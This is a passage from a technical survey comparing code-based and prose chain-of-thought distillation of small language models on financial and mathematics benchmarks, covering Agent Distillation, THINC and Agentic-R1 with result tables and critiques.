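| 13B | 60.05 | 71.75 | 62.60 | 76.79 |
| 70B | 70.10 | 76.81 | 76.61 | 81.42 |

On TAT-QA, the executor raised the smallest model's score by 17.8 points and the largest model's by 4.8. The executor also counts items and copies extracted phrases into the answer, so some of the gain may not come from arithmetic.

With tools on both sides, the program student led TAT-LLM by 17 of the 831 test questions after round one and by 36 after round two. The two systems differ in much more than trace format:

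| | TAT-LLM | Dong and colleagues' student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model |
| Source of traces | Templates that convert human derivations | A 72B teacher that sees the derivations |
| Training questions | TAT-QA, alone or with two other financial datasets | Only TAT-QA questions with derivations |
| Answers copied from the report | Included in training | Mostly excluded |
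| Weights trained | All of them in the version that scored 82.67 | A small added set |
| Second round on failed questions | No | Yes |

The newer starting model alone could explain a lead of this size, so the comparison is little evidence that Python works better than written steps when a tool does the calculation in both cases.

### GPT-4 programs in earlier students

*Fine-tuning Smaller Language Models for Question Answering over Financial Documents* (Phogat, Puranam and colleagues, 2024) used known calculations as hints for a teacher model two years before Dong and colleagues did. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with the required operations, such as adding 35 and 39 and dividing by 2. GPT-4 then wrote a program that began with the formula as a comment, stored the figures in named variables and computed the answer. The researchers discarded programs with wrong answers and trained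 five student models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on the rest.

GPT-4 also judged which skills had improved. The table shows FinQA results for four of the student models before and after training. The accuracy before training is the higher of the scores from two prompting methods, and the skill scores after training come from a single pass through the data.

| Student | Accuracy | Correct formula | All figures found | Code runs |
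|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 57.6 → 73.5 | 69.2 → 82.9 | 82.8 → 90.2 | 94.3 → 96.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 → 76.6 | 53.1 → 84.2 | 67.0 → 90.7 | 56.7 → 99.5 |
| Orca-2 7B | 15.3 → 71.6 | 27.9 → 76.9 | 57.5 → 90.7 | 10.9 → 92.0 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 70.4 → 77.6 | 79.2 → 84.6 | 65.3 → 90.5 | 98.2 → 96.9 |

Phi-3-mini could already write code that ran, so its 16-point gain in accuracy came mainly from other skills. Some of the gain came from better formulas, although many of its low-rated answers before training had simply omitted the formula. The four students started at very different levels, but after training all of them found the required figures about 90% of the time. Phogat and colleagues trained only on programs, so these skill scores cannot be used to compare programs with prose as training data.

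The best student, Phi-3-medium, came within a point of GPT-4 on FinQA. On TAT-QA's arithmetic questions, it scored 93.73% and GPT-4 scored 93.00%. These scores aren't comparable with Dong and colleagues' 87.00%, because the test questions and scoring differ.

The students' skills were also fairly specific to the form of the questions they trained on. ConvFinQA presents similar financial problems as conversations in which later questions depend on earlier ones. Phi-3-medium solved 60.1% of them with a few examples in its prompt, but only 53.4% after training on FinQA. Replacing several thousand of the FinQA training questions with 500 conversational ones, which left 1,000 from FinQA, raised its score to 79.6%.

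Both teams depend on calculations that experts wrote, which most companies don't have for their own documents. In *Synthesizing question answering data from financial documents*, Harsha, Phogat and colleagues call this manual annotation a bottleneck and propose a system of AI agents to generate the questions and answers instead.

### Programs and prose on the same tables

No study appears to have trained otherwise identical CoT and PoT students on FinQA or TAT-QA, but several have prompted one model in both formats without training it. In Chen and colleagues' original experiments with program-of-thought prompting, programs beat CoT by about 20 points on FinQA and ConvFinQA and by about 8 on TAT-QA. CoT trailed on FinQA even though Chen and colleagues accepted its answers if they were within 0.1% of the reference, because the model could not calculate large numbers precisely.

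Scores for the same model and format also vary between papers. Phogat and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 78.46% of FinQA with programs, but Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) got only 69.38% from it with program-of-thought prompts in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*. Their system raised the score to 75.32% by having a smaller model pick out the relevant facts first and by choosing better examples for the prompt.

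The advantage of programs depends on how much calculation a question needs. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 14 financial indicators, using 95 annual reports from Chinese liquor companies. One indicator, operating cash flow, appears directly in the report. The others must be calculated from one or two financial statements. The table shows accuracy for three Qwen3 models.

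| Model | Look-up: CoT | Look-up: program | One statement: CoT | One statement: program | Two statements: CoT | Two statements: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 88.4 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 32B | 92.6 | 68.4 | 51.1 | 60.4 | 12.6 | 26.5 |
| 235B | 92.6 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 29.3 | 42.7 |

For simple look-ups, asking for a program lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by 22 and 24 points. Training might well fix this drop, but Dong and colleagues' filter removed most look-ups, so their test set favors programs. The gains on calculations also reflect more than the format, because in the program condition the model first listed the figures and formulas in a separate step and could repair its code after an error.

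Retrieving the relevant information as a separate step may matter as much as using code. In *TabularMath* (2025), code gave more stable results than prose reasoning but was often no more accurate. Models improved substantially when the prompt specified which information to retrieve.

Programs have a clearer advantage in token use. On the hardest questions in *FinanceReasoning* (2025), GPT-4o used about 54,000 tokens with programs and 173,000 with CoT, and the programs were more accurate. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate in prose as GPT-4o was with programs, but it used 742,000 tokens.

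Whether programs or text reasoning works better can depend on the table's layout. Jin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Table-r1*, had models write programs that look up cells by their headers instead of copying the numbers into variables. On ordinary tables from WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o scored 74.3% with programs and 63.2% with text. On HiTab, where headers have several levels, it scored 76.4% with programs and 82.4% with text. In a sample of errors by 7B models, calculation mistakes were the most common error in text reasoning, while HiTab's complex headers led programs to select the wrong cells more often.

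Jin and colleagues trained a 7B code model on a larger model's solutions, then applied reinforcement learning in which it could answer with either a program or text. The model wrote programs for 95% of WikiTableQuestions problems and 91% of HiTab problems, and tended to use text for simple look-ups in tables with dense headers. Training without the choice between programs and text lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on WikiTableQuestions and 3.1 on HiTab.

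## Training small agents that write and run code

In most of the experiments so far, the student wrote one program and never saw the result. An agent repeatedly writes code, reads what the interpreter returns and decides what to do next, so it can recover from a crash or a useless search. Kang and colleagues trained small models to work this way and named the method Agent Distillation. Their 3B agent had a higher average score than a 7B student trained on prose, but most of its advantage came from looking up facts, and the 7B student still scored higher on mathematics.

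### What the student learns from each trace

The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solves a question in cycles of thought, code and observation. The thought is reasoning in prose, the code is Python, and the observation is whatever the code prints. The code can also call a search function, which returns passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. To finish, the agent calls `final_answer`. A short trace for the question "What is the largest prime factor of 8,051?" could be:

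| Part | Content | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | I will factor the number with SymPy. | Yes |
| Code 1 | `from sympy import factorint; print(factorint(8051))` | Yes |
| Observation 1 | `{83: 1, 97: 1}` | No |
| Thought 2 | The prime factors are 83 and 97, so the largest is 97. | Yes |
| Code 2 | `final_answer(97)` | Yes |

The loss for one trace is

L = −Σₜ log p_S(rₜ, aₜ | x, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

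where x is the question and rₜ, aₜ and oₜ are the thought, code and observation in cycle t. For the example, this gives two terms:

L = −log p_S(r₁, a₁ | x) − log p_S(r₂, a₂ | x, r₁, a₁, o₁)

The loss conditions on the observation o₁ but never treats it as a target, so the student learns to use it but not to write it. If observations counted in the loss, training would push the student to factor 8,051 without the interpreter and to memorize passages from Wikipedia.

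Kang and colleagues took 2,000 training questions from MATH and 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They collected one trace per question and kept the roughly 2,000 whose final answers were correct. The students were the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. For comparison, they trained the same models on CoT traces from the same teacher.

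### A better start for the teacher

The teacher was worse at mathematics when it worked as an agent than when it reasoned in prose. The table shows its accuracy on the training questions. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, the hardest.

| Teacher's format | HotpotQA | MATH, levels 2–3 | MATH, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 40.9 | 89.8 | 71.1 |
| Agent | 59.3 | 78.4 | 58.4 |
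| Agent with first-thought prefix | 60.8 | 83.4 | 67.1 |

Kang and colleagues noticed that the teacher's CoT solutions usually opened with a plan, such as "To solve this problem, we need to identify...", while its agent traces often went straight to a calculation. Their remedy, the first-thought prefix, is to prompt the teacher for a CoT solution and place its first step at the start of the agent's first thought. The teacher then completes the thought and continues as an agent. The student needs no prefix at test time.

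The prefix also enlarges the training set. At these success rates, the answer filter would keep about 1,370 mathematics traces from the plain agent, 1,500 from the agent with the prefix and 1,610 from CoT. Some of the prefix's benefit may therefore come from extra traces on harder questions.

The first thought can matter, as in the problem of finding the smallest C such that multiplying a vector by the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, −2) never makes it more than C times as long. A 3B agent trained without the prefix computed the largest absolute eigenvalue and answered 2. The agent trained with the prefix first identified the largest singular value as the quantity to compute, and correctly answered 4. Both programs ran without error, so the interpreter could not have exposed the mistake.

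On factual questions, the prefix led students to search less, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it encourages them to rely on their own faulty knowledge. Their example is not convincing. When asked who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived, the student correctly named Euclid from memory and went wrong only afterwards, when it picked a search result about Euclid, Ohio.

### More attempts for the student

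Small agents often write code that fails. Self-consistent action generation deals with this at test time. At every step, the student samples eight candidate pairs of thought and code, runs them all, discards those that cause errors, and continues with one that produced the most common output among the rest. Unlike ordinary majority voting, which compares only final answers, this method also votes on intermediate results.

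It reduced both malformed code and crashes, especially for the 0.5B student. It cannot help when most candidates share a misconception, such as using eigenvalues where the problem calls for singular values.

### Agents compared with chain-of-thought students

The table gives two individual scores and three averages. The mathematics average covers MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), GSM-Hard (GSM8K questions with very large numbers), AIME and the olympiad set OlymMATH. The factual average covers HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. "Both additions" means the first-thought prefix and self-consistent action generation.

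| Student | Training | MATH500 | GSM-Hard | Mathematics | Factual | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | CoT | 28.6 | 28.6 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| 0.5B | CoT with retrieved passages | 28.0 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.5B | Agent | 30.4 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| 0.5B | Agent, both additions | 34.4 | 40.8 | 20.3 | 23.6 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | CoT | 46.4 | 51.0 | 26.1 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
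| 1.5B | CoT with retrieved passages | 48.6 | 48.6 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| 1.5B | Agent | 46.8 | 54.8 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | Agent, both additions | 50.6 | 60.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| 3B | CoT | 61.8 | 56.8 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 3B | CoT with retrieved passages | 59.6 | 53.2 | 30.7 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| 3B | Agent | 54.0 | 64.2 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| 3B | Agent, both additions | 60.2 | 65.4 | 37.1 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
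| 7B | CoT | 72.6 | 67.6 | 39.2 | 27.9 | 33.5 |
| 7B | CoT with retrieved passages | 68.0 | 60.6 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| 7B | Agent | 62.2 | 72.0 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 39.9 |
| 7B | Agent, both additions | 67.8 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 42.7 |

Without the additions, agents beat CoT students by 10 to 14 points on factual questions. On math questions, the three smaller agents led by about one point and the 7B agent trailed by 1.5 points.

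Kang and colleagues emphasize that their agents match CoT students of the next larger size, which is true of the average over all eight tests but not of mathematics. In mathematics, the 0.5B agent with both additions averaged 20.3%, compared with 26.1% for the 1.5B CoT student. The 1.5B and 3B agents also each scored about two points below the next larger CoT student.

Training partly taught the students how to act as agents. When prompted to act as agents before training, the 0.5B model averaged 1.8% over the eight tests, the 1.5B model 7.9% and the 3B model 21.2%. The 7B model already averaged 36.5%, more than its CoT-trained version, and training it as an agent added only about three points.

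### Separating code from retrieval and extra samples

The CoT students answered factual questions from memory, while the agents could search Wikipedia. Giving CoT students retrieved passages for each question, in both training and testing, makes the comparison fairer. This closed more than half of the gap on factual questions for the 0.5B and 1.5B students, but only about 30% of it for the 3B student and 10% for the 7B student. These questions often need more than one search, because the first fact is needed to know what to look up next. Larger agents also searched more often, while smaller ones tended to rely on the first document they found.

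The code in these factual traces mostly passes a query to the search function and prints the result. An agent that issued search commands in another format might do just as well, so the factual scores are not evidence that Python is a better language for reasoning.

GSM-Hard is a better test of execution, and the agents led on it by 2.6 to 7.4 points before the additions, though the smallest lead is only 13 of 500 questions. In 2022, programs had raised Codex's accuracy on questions of this kind by 38 points. The 3B CoT student already solves more than half of these questions in prose, which leaves less room for an interpreter to improve accuracy.

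Extra sampling accounts for much of the rest. The 3B agent averaged 33.1% in mathematics with neither the prefix nor the extra sampling, 32.7% with the prefix alone and 37.1% with both. Nearly all of its lead over the CoT student therefore came from a method that draws eight samples per step, while the CoT student had one attempt. The prefix alone did help the 7B agent, raising its mathematics average from 37.7% to 41.2%.

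To check the effect of sampling, Kang and colleagues gave 3B CoT students majority voting with the same sampling budget. Voting widened the CoT student's lead on MATH but barely helped it on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the agent stayed ahead on AIME. The AIME result favors code on hard problems, but it rests on only 90 questions, of which the agent with both additions solved 14 and the CoT student without voting solved 5.

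*AgentMath* (2025) reports a similar advantage for larger students. An 8B model trained on traces with tool use scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 than one trained with identical settings on purely textual reasoning.

### Why prose keeps its lead on MATH500

CoT students outperform agent students on MATH500 only at the larger sizes, by 7.8 points at 3B and 10.4 at 7B. One cause is that the teacher solved 79.2% of MATH500 in prose but only 69.2% as an agent, so the agent students learned from its weaker mode.

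The students had also been trained far more on prose reasoning than on the agent format, so Agent Distillation had to teach a mostly new format while CoT distillation repeated a familiar one. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), their instruction tuning included the chain-of-thought data made for Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model. Before any distillation, the 3B model solved 62.8% of MATH500 in prose and 30.5% as an agent. Agent training raised its agent score to 54.0%, while CoT training left its prose score almost unchanged at 61.8%.

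CoT distillation lowered the 3B student's average over all eight tests to 27.7%, from 29.2% when it was only prompted. Almost all of the drop comes from HotpotQA, where the reported score fell from 38.6% to 26.8%. The 38.6% looks doubtful because it exceeds the 32B teacher's 36.8% in the same format and is identical to the score listed for the prompted 3B agent. On the other seven tests, the prompted and CoT-trained 3B models are nearly tied. CoT training added 2.6 points at 0.5B, about one at 1.5B and 0.4 at 7B, so even without the doubtful score it was a weak baseline for most of these students.

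Some of prose's lead could come from models having memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some endings are easy to guess, so *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) counted only problems that a model completed closely and models from other families generally did not. That still left 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the 1.5B version.

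A model that has seen a problem may also have seen its written solution, which would help a CoT student more directly than an agent, but neither study tested this. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 7B agent solved 52 fewer problems than the CoT student and Anand's stricter count covers only 57.

Finally, some problems call for analysis more than calculation. When asked for the exact value of arcsin(−1/2) in radians, a 3B agent ran Python, got −0.5236, and incorrectly converted the decimal to 5π/6. The CoT student reasoned from the unit circle to the correct answer, −π/6.

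Another problem was to find the range of (arccos x)² + (arcsin x)². The agent's code correctly found the minimum, π²/8, but the agent then concluded that the range has no upper limit. The CoT student checked the endpoints and found the maximum, 5π²/4. In both problems, the interpreter worked correctly and the error was in the agent's reasoning around the code.

The first-thought prefix helped 3B agents on level 4 and 5 problems, although their precalculus scores still fell. *Agentic-R1* (2025) instead trains one student on traces from two teachers, one that uses tools and one that reasons only in text. The student can then choose a strategy for each problem.

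### Students and teachers specialized in code

Since agents act by writing Python, a model with extra training on code might make a better student. Kang and colleagues tested this by using Qwen2.5-Coder models as the 32B teacher, the 1.5B student or both. All four students used self-consistent action generation.

| Teacher | Student | Mathematics | Factual | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 30.6 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
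| Code | General | 30.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| General | Code | 30.4 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Code | Code | 30.7 | 29.7 | 30.2 |

Average math scores differ by less than half a point. The code-specialized student did slightly worse on factual questions, and the code-specialized teacher slightly better, but neither difference is large enough to guide a choice.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose Mixed Distillation experiments found a much larger advantage for programs in CodeLlama than in LLaMA 2. But the general Qwen2.5 models, unlike LLaMA 2, had already been trained on much of the same code as their specialized counterparts. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) notes that their pretraining included coding data from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the Qwen2.5 technical report says their instruction tuning used Qwen2.5-Coder's instruction data. More training on code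 probably stops helping beyond some point.

The sampling method may also hide a difference, because it discards code that crashes. With eight independent samples, a student that writes valid Python 70% of the time would almost always produce at least one program that runs, so a student that manages 90% gains little. A comparison without extra sampling would show whether specialized students make fewer coding errors.

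### Mistakes that build up over several steps

Kang and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 students. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe et al., 2026) used the same loss to train eight students from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. Accuracy gains from distillation on MATH ranged from 8.5 points for Gemma 3 4B to 28.2 points for Qwen3 0.6B. The method therefore works beyond one model family, although the study has no CoT students for comparison.

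It also finds that distilled agents tend to repeat nearly the same search query after it has failed. Smaller students do this more, and the problem grows as a trace gets longer. Neither penalizing repeated words during generation nor training on shorter teacher traces fixed it.

Cao and colleagues instead had each student attempt the training questions and then trained it to prefer the teacher's trace over its own. The training signal was stronger when the student's attempt was more repetitive than the teacher's or ended in a different answer. This raised the students' accuracy by nearly five points on average and cut their token use by 21%.

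Agents are especially exposed to the mismatch between training on a teacher's text and continuing from one's own. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, use a classic result from robotics to describe it. If a student departs from the teacher with probability ε at each of H steps, and a mistake can lead to situations that no training trace covered, the expected number of extra errors is at most

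εH(H − 1)/2

If the student has instead trained on situations it reaches itself, the limit is εH. With ε = 0.02, the two limits are 0.9 and 0.2 errors over ten steps, and 0.2 and 0.1 over five, the most steps that Kang and colleagues allowed. These are worst cases, and the comparison assumes that ε is the same under both kinds of training.

To collect such situations, Lyu and colleagues let the student attempt a task and had a 72B Qwen2.5 teacher correct only its first mistake. The student then continued, and they kept the trace if it reached the right answer. They compared the results with Agent Distillation on the same number of tasks, again with a Qwen2.5 7B student. Over eight mathematics and factual tests, ordinary imitation averaged 43.0% and training on corrected attempts averaged 46.1%. Reinforcement learning, in which the student practices and receives rewards for good results, raised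 the average to 52.3%, just above the teacher's 51.1%.

The imitation student in this study solved 72.8% of MATH500, about the same as Kang and colleagues' 7B CoT student, so the CoT lead on that test may depend on the teacher and the amount of data. The two studies also scored answers differently. Lyu and colleagues used a judge model, which may accept answers that an exact match would reject.

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, also found that imitation had limited benefits. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on a 235B teacher's tool-use traces raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks only from 21.3% to 22.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached 26.1%. Adding rewards for choosing the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order, and for making no failed calls brought it to 28.6%. This student benefited more from practice guided by the teacher's choice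 of tools than from imitating its complete traces.

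## Reasoning models that work mainly in code

Most of the agents in the previous section began as models that wrote fairly short solutions. A reasoning model already writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so code has to improve on a much stronger method. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) introduced THINC, which moves most of this reasoning into programs. Its 4-billion-parameter student averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 65.0% for the model it started from. Fine-tuning on code traces first lowered the average to 48.1%, and only reinforcement learning then raised it above the starting model's score.

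### When the text does the work

Hwang and colleagues object that in an interleaved trace, the text often completes the derivation and the code only repeats or checks it. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 7 or 11. An interleaved trace might read:

> There are 142 multiples of 7 and 90 multiples of 11. The 13 multiples of 77 are in both groups, so the answer is 142 + 90 − 13 = 219. Let me check this in Python.

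```python
sevens = 142
elevens = 90
both = 13
print(sevens + elevens - both)
```

The program prints 219, which seems to confirm the answer. But there are only 12 multiples of 77 up to 1,000, so the correct answer is 220. The trace copies the mistake into the code as a constant, where the interpreter cannot detect it. In a code-centered trace, the program does the counting:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
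    if n % 7 == 0 or n % 11 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

This prints 220. Cheng and colleagues show a real case from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. The problem was to count the different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads with no three neighboring beads of the same color, and the correct answer is 88. The model first derived 75.625 in text, which cannot be a count. It then ran Python once, with its faulty assumptions written in as constants, and integer division turned the result into 75.

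### How THINC builds its traces

A THINC trace has the form

(q, t₁, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂, …, c_N, o_N, a)

where q is the question, t₁ is an opening plan in text, each cᵢ is a block of code, oᵢ is its output and a is the answer. An interleaved trace would have a new passage of text before every block.

The teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, received three worked examples in this format and wrote one solution per problem. Hwang and colleagues kept a trace only if its answer was correct, every code block ran without an error, it had at least three blocks, and the plan took up less than half of its tokens. This left 12,200 traces, which they used to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Unlike Agent Distillation, they included the interpreter's output in the loss, after finding that leaving it out made no significant difference.

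The requirements on blocks and planning text enforce the format, but they don't ensure that the reasoning is sound. Some of the reasoning is also still in natural language, because the teacher is prompted to put it in code comments. In one of the worked examples, about coloring a grid, the comments contain most of the argument and the code evaluates short formulas. A false claim in a comment causes no error when the code runs. Each block also runs in a fresh Python process, so later blocks have to copy earlier results as constants, though those results come from the interpreter.

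One problem from AIME 2026 asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. The 4B student's plan rewrote the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then settled on trying all the pairs. Rewritten more compactly, its first block did this:

```python
from itertools import combinations
values = {a + b + a * b for a, b in combinations(range(1, 101), 2)}
print(sum(v <= 100 for v in values))
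```

It prints 70, the correct answer, and the other four blocks only check it. So code still served mostly as a verifier here, but the result it verified also came from code. The rewritten expression also gives a short solution in text. Adding 1 to each integer gives the numbers from 2 to 101, and the ones that count are products of two different factors greater than 1. That excludes 26 primes and four squares of primes, leaving 100 − 30 = 70. Brute force is useful for a small model because it works without this last insight, which the model might miss.

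### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning lowered the 4B student's average from 65.0% in text to 48.1%, and the 1.7B student's from 32.2% to 18.1%. Hwang and colleagues expected a drop because this stage was meant to teach the format.

During reinforcement learning, the student attempts each problem eight times and receives a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt's weight in training is

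A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, each has a weight of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58, so training makes the successful solutions more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the problem teaches nothing. Hwang and colleagues therefore removed problems that the student always solved after the first stage.

This added about 30 points for the 4B student and 25 for the 1.7B one. The table shows percent accuracy after reinforcement learning, averaged over 16 attempts per problem with a limit of 32,000 tokens. HMMT is a high-school contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

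| Model | Reasoning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Text | 47.3 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 32.2 |
| THINC-1.7B | Code-centered | 59.0 | 50.2 | 42.9 | 39.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Text | 79.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Text, Python offered | 77.3 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
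| ASTER-4B | Interleaved | 78.8 | 84.6 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| THINC-4B | Code-centered | 88.3 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the teacher | Code-centered | 74.8 | 64.0 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 45.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Text | 90.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 75.2 |

The student's 13-point lead over its teacher is less impressive because the teacher had only three examples of an unfamiliar format. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, which allowed 80,000 tokens, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.8% of AIME 2025 in text. The format probably lowered the teacher's accuracy considerably, much as working as an agent did for Kang and colleagues' teacher.

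THINC-4B wrote an average of 349 lines of code per problem, compared with 102 for ASTER-4B, an interleaved student. Its responses averaged 13,500 tokens, or about 39 per line of code. That is high for code alone, so the opening plan, comments and printed results probably make up much of each response.

In 99.2% of THINC-4B's solutions, the final answer appeared in the output of at least one code block. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that the student reasons through code. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the figure also counts solutions where the code only confirms an answer from the text, such as the erroneous 219 above.

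THINC-4B still reached the right answer in 64% to 69% of cases when its first one to three code blocks all failed, and in 33% when its first five did. ASTER-4B's success rate fell from 52% after one failure to 19% after five. The two models failed on different problems, and few solutions begin with five failures, so the difference after one failure is better evidence than the difference after five.

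### The comparison with an interleaved student

Hwang and colleagues use ASTER-4B in place of an ablation because it has the same starting model as THINC-4B and a similar reinforcement learning procedure. ASTER-4B made 11.1 tool calls per problem, compared with THINC-4B's 6.1, and wrote 15,400 tokens. Its average score was 4.3 points lower, but each average has a 95% margin of error of more than four points.

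ASTER's training differed from THINC's in more than the format. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20B as the teacher and about 4,000 traces, a third as many as THINC. Its Python process kept its variables between calls, and the student could make up to 50 calls in training instead of 40. Zhang, He and colleagues also report a higher AIME 2024 score for ASTER-4B, 82.3% instead of 78.8%. With their figures, THINC-4B leads by only about 2.4 points on the four benchmarks common to both papers.

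Before reinforcement learning the two formats were almost tied on AIME 2024, where THINC-4B solved 63.5% and ASTER-4B 62.5%. For the smaller students, the order after reinforcement learning is the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues found at 4B:

| Student, after reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTER-1.7B, interleaved | 64.6 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 26.3 |
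| THINC-1.7B, code-centered | 59.0 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 22.7 |

Hwang and colleagues leave ASTER-1.7B out of their comparison, so these scores come from separate evaluations. But the two papers' results for the untrained 1.7B model differ by only about two points on average, which is too little to explain a seven-point gap. The evidence therefore doesn't show that removing text between code blocks generally produces a better student.

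The THINC paper has no ablations of its four filters. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted 45,000 interleaved traces by number of tool calls. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on the 4,000 traces with at least nine calls did best on AIME 2025, followed by the students trained on the full set, the 37,000 traces with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. This result supports requiring several code blocks, although the experiment used interleaved traces and a much higher threshold. It doesn't support limiting the planning text.

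*ASTER* also tests whether fine-tuning on code traces before reinforcement learning helps at all. With the same 4B model, fine-tuning on the 45,000 traces led to a better final result than skipping fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on two older trace collections, in which most solutions made only one or two calls, did no better than skipping it. One of these collections consists of text solutions with calculations rewritten as code, which is similar to what Hwang and colleagues criticize.

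Text between tool calls may still be useful. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that deliberate reasoning before a tool call worked better than quick, frequent calls. THINC allows such reasoning in text only once, at the start.

### Joining a text solution to a tool solution

A student can also learn both methods and choose between them. *Agentic-R1* (Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, July 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 as the text teacher and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the tool teacher. The student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long CoT traces.

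Du and colleagues selected problems on which one method was likely to have an advantage. For each, they picked one teacher at random to go first, collected a solution from both, and built the trace according to which solutions were correct:

| First solution | Second solution | Training trace | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Both, joined by a sentence about changing method | 1,393 |
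| Correct | Correct | Both, with the second as a check | 685 |
| Correct | Wrong | First solution only | 600 |
| Wrong | Wrong | None | 0 |

A typical joining sentence describes text reasoning as too tedious and code as worth trying. The first solution also had a random token limit, and exceeding it counted as a failure, so some traces show a switch away from a method that was only slow.

The loss leaves out failed first solutions, code blocks that caused errors and all interpreter output. Failed attempts stay in the context, so the student learns to continue after them without learning to write them. This approach is more cautious than the training on incorrect long CoT traces described earlier.

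The masking also affects which method the student tries first. Suppose the tool teacher succeeds on 80% of problems of some type and the text teacher on 40%. Each teacher goes first equally often, but the loss includes only successful first attempts, so it includes twice as many with tools as with text. The student can therefore learn which method suits a problem, even though the traces don't label the better method.

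In a second stage, which Du and colleagues call self-distillation, the student attempted each problem 16 times. They added a teacher's verification to some correct attempts and a teacher's correction to some wrong ones, then trained the student again. The table shows accuracy with a 32,768-token limit. DeepMath-L has 87 problems with answers above 100,000 in absolute value, and Combinatorics300 has 300 counting problems with answers above 10,000. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

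| Student | DeepMath-L | Combinatorics300 | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, text only | 56.3 | 44.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 84.8 | 63.1 |
| After joined traces | 59.3 | 49.4 | 82.4 | 40.7 | 82.2 | 62.8 |
| After self-distillation | 65.3 | 52.0 | 93.3 | 40.7 | 85.8 | 67.4 |

The joined traces helped on problems with large numbers and hurt on MATH500 and AMC, so the average hardly changed. With only 4,096 tokens, the average rose from 47.4% to 49.3%, probably because a short program can replace a long calculation.

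The overall gain came from self-distillation, in which the teacher added only text because the student coded much worse than the teacher. Du and colleagues did not give the starting model the same second stage without tools, so some of the gain may be unrelated to code. However, the largest improvements were on the two sets with large answers, where an interpreter should help.

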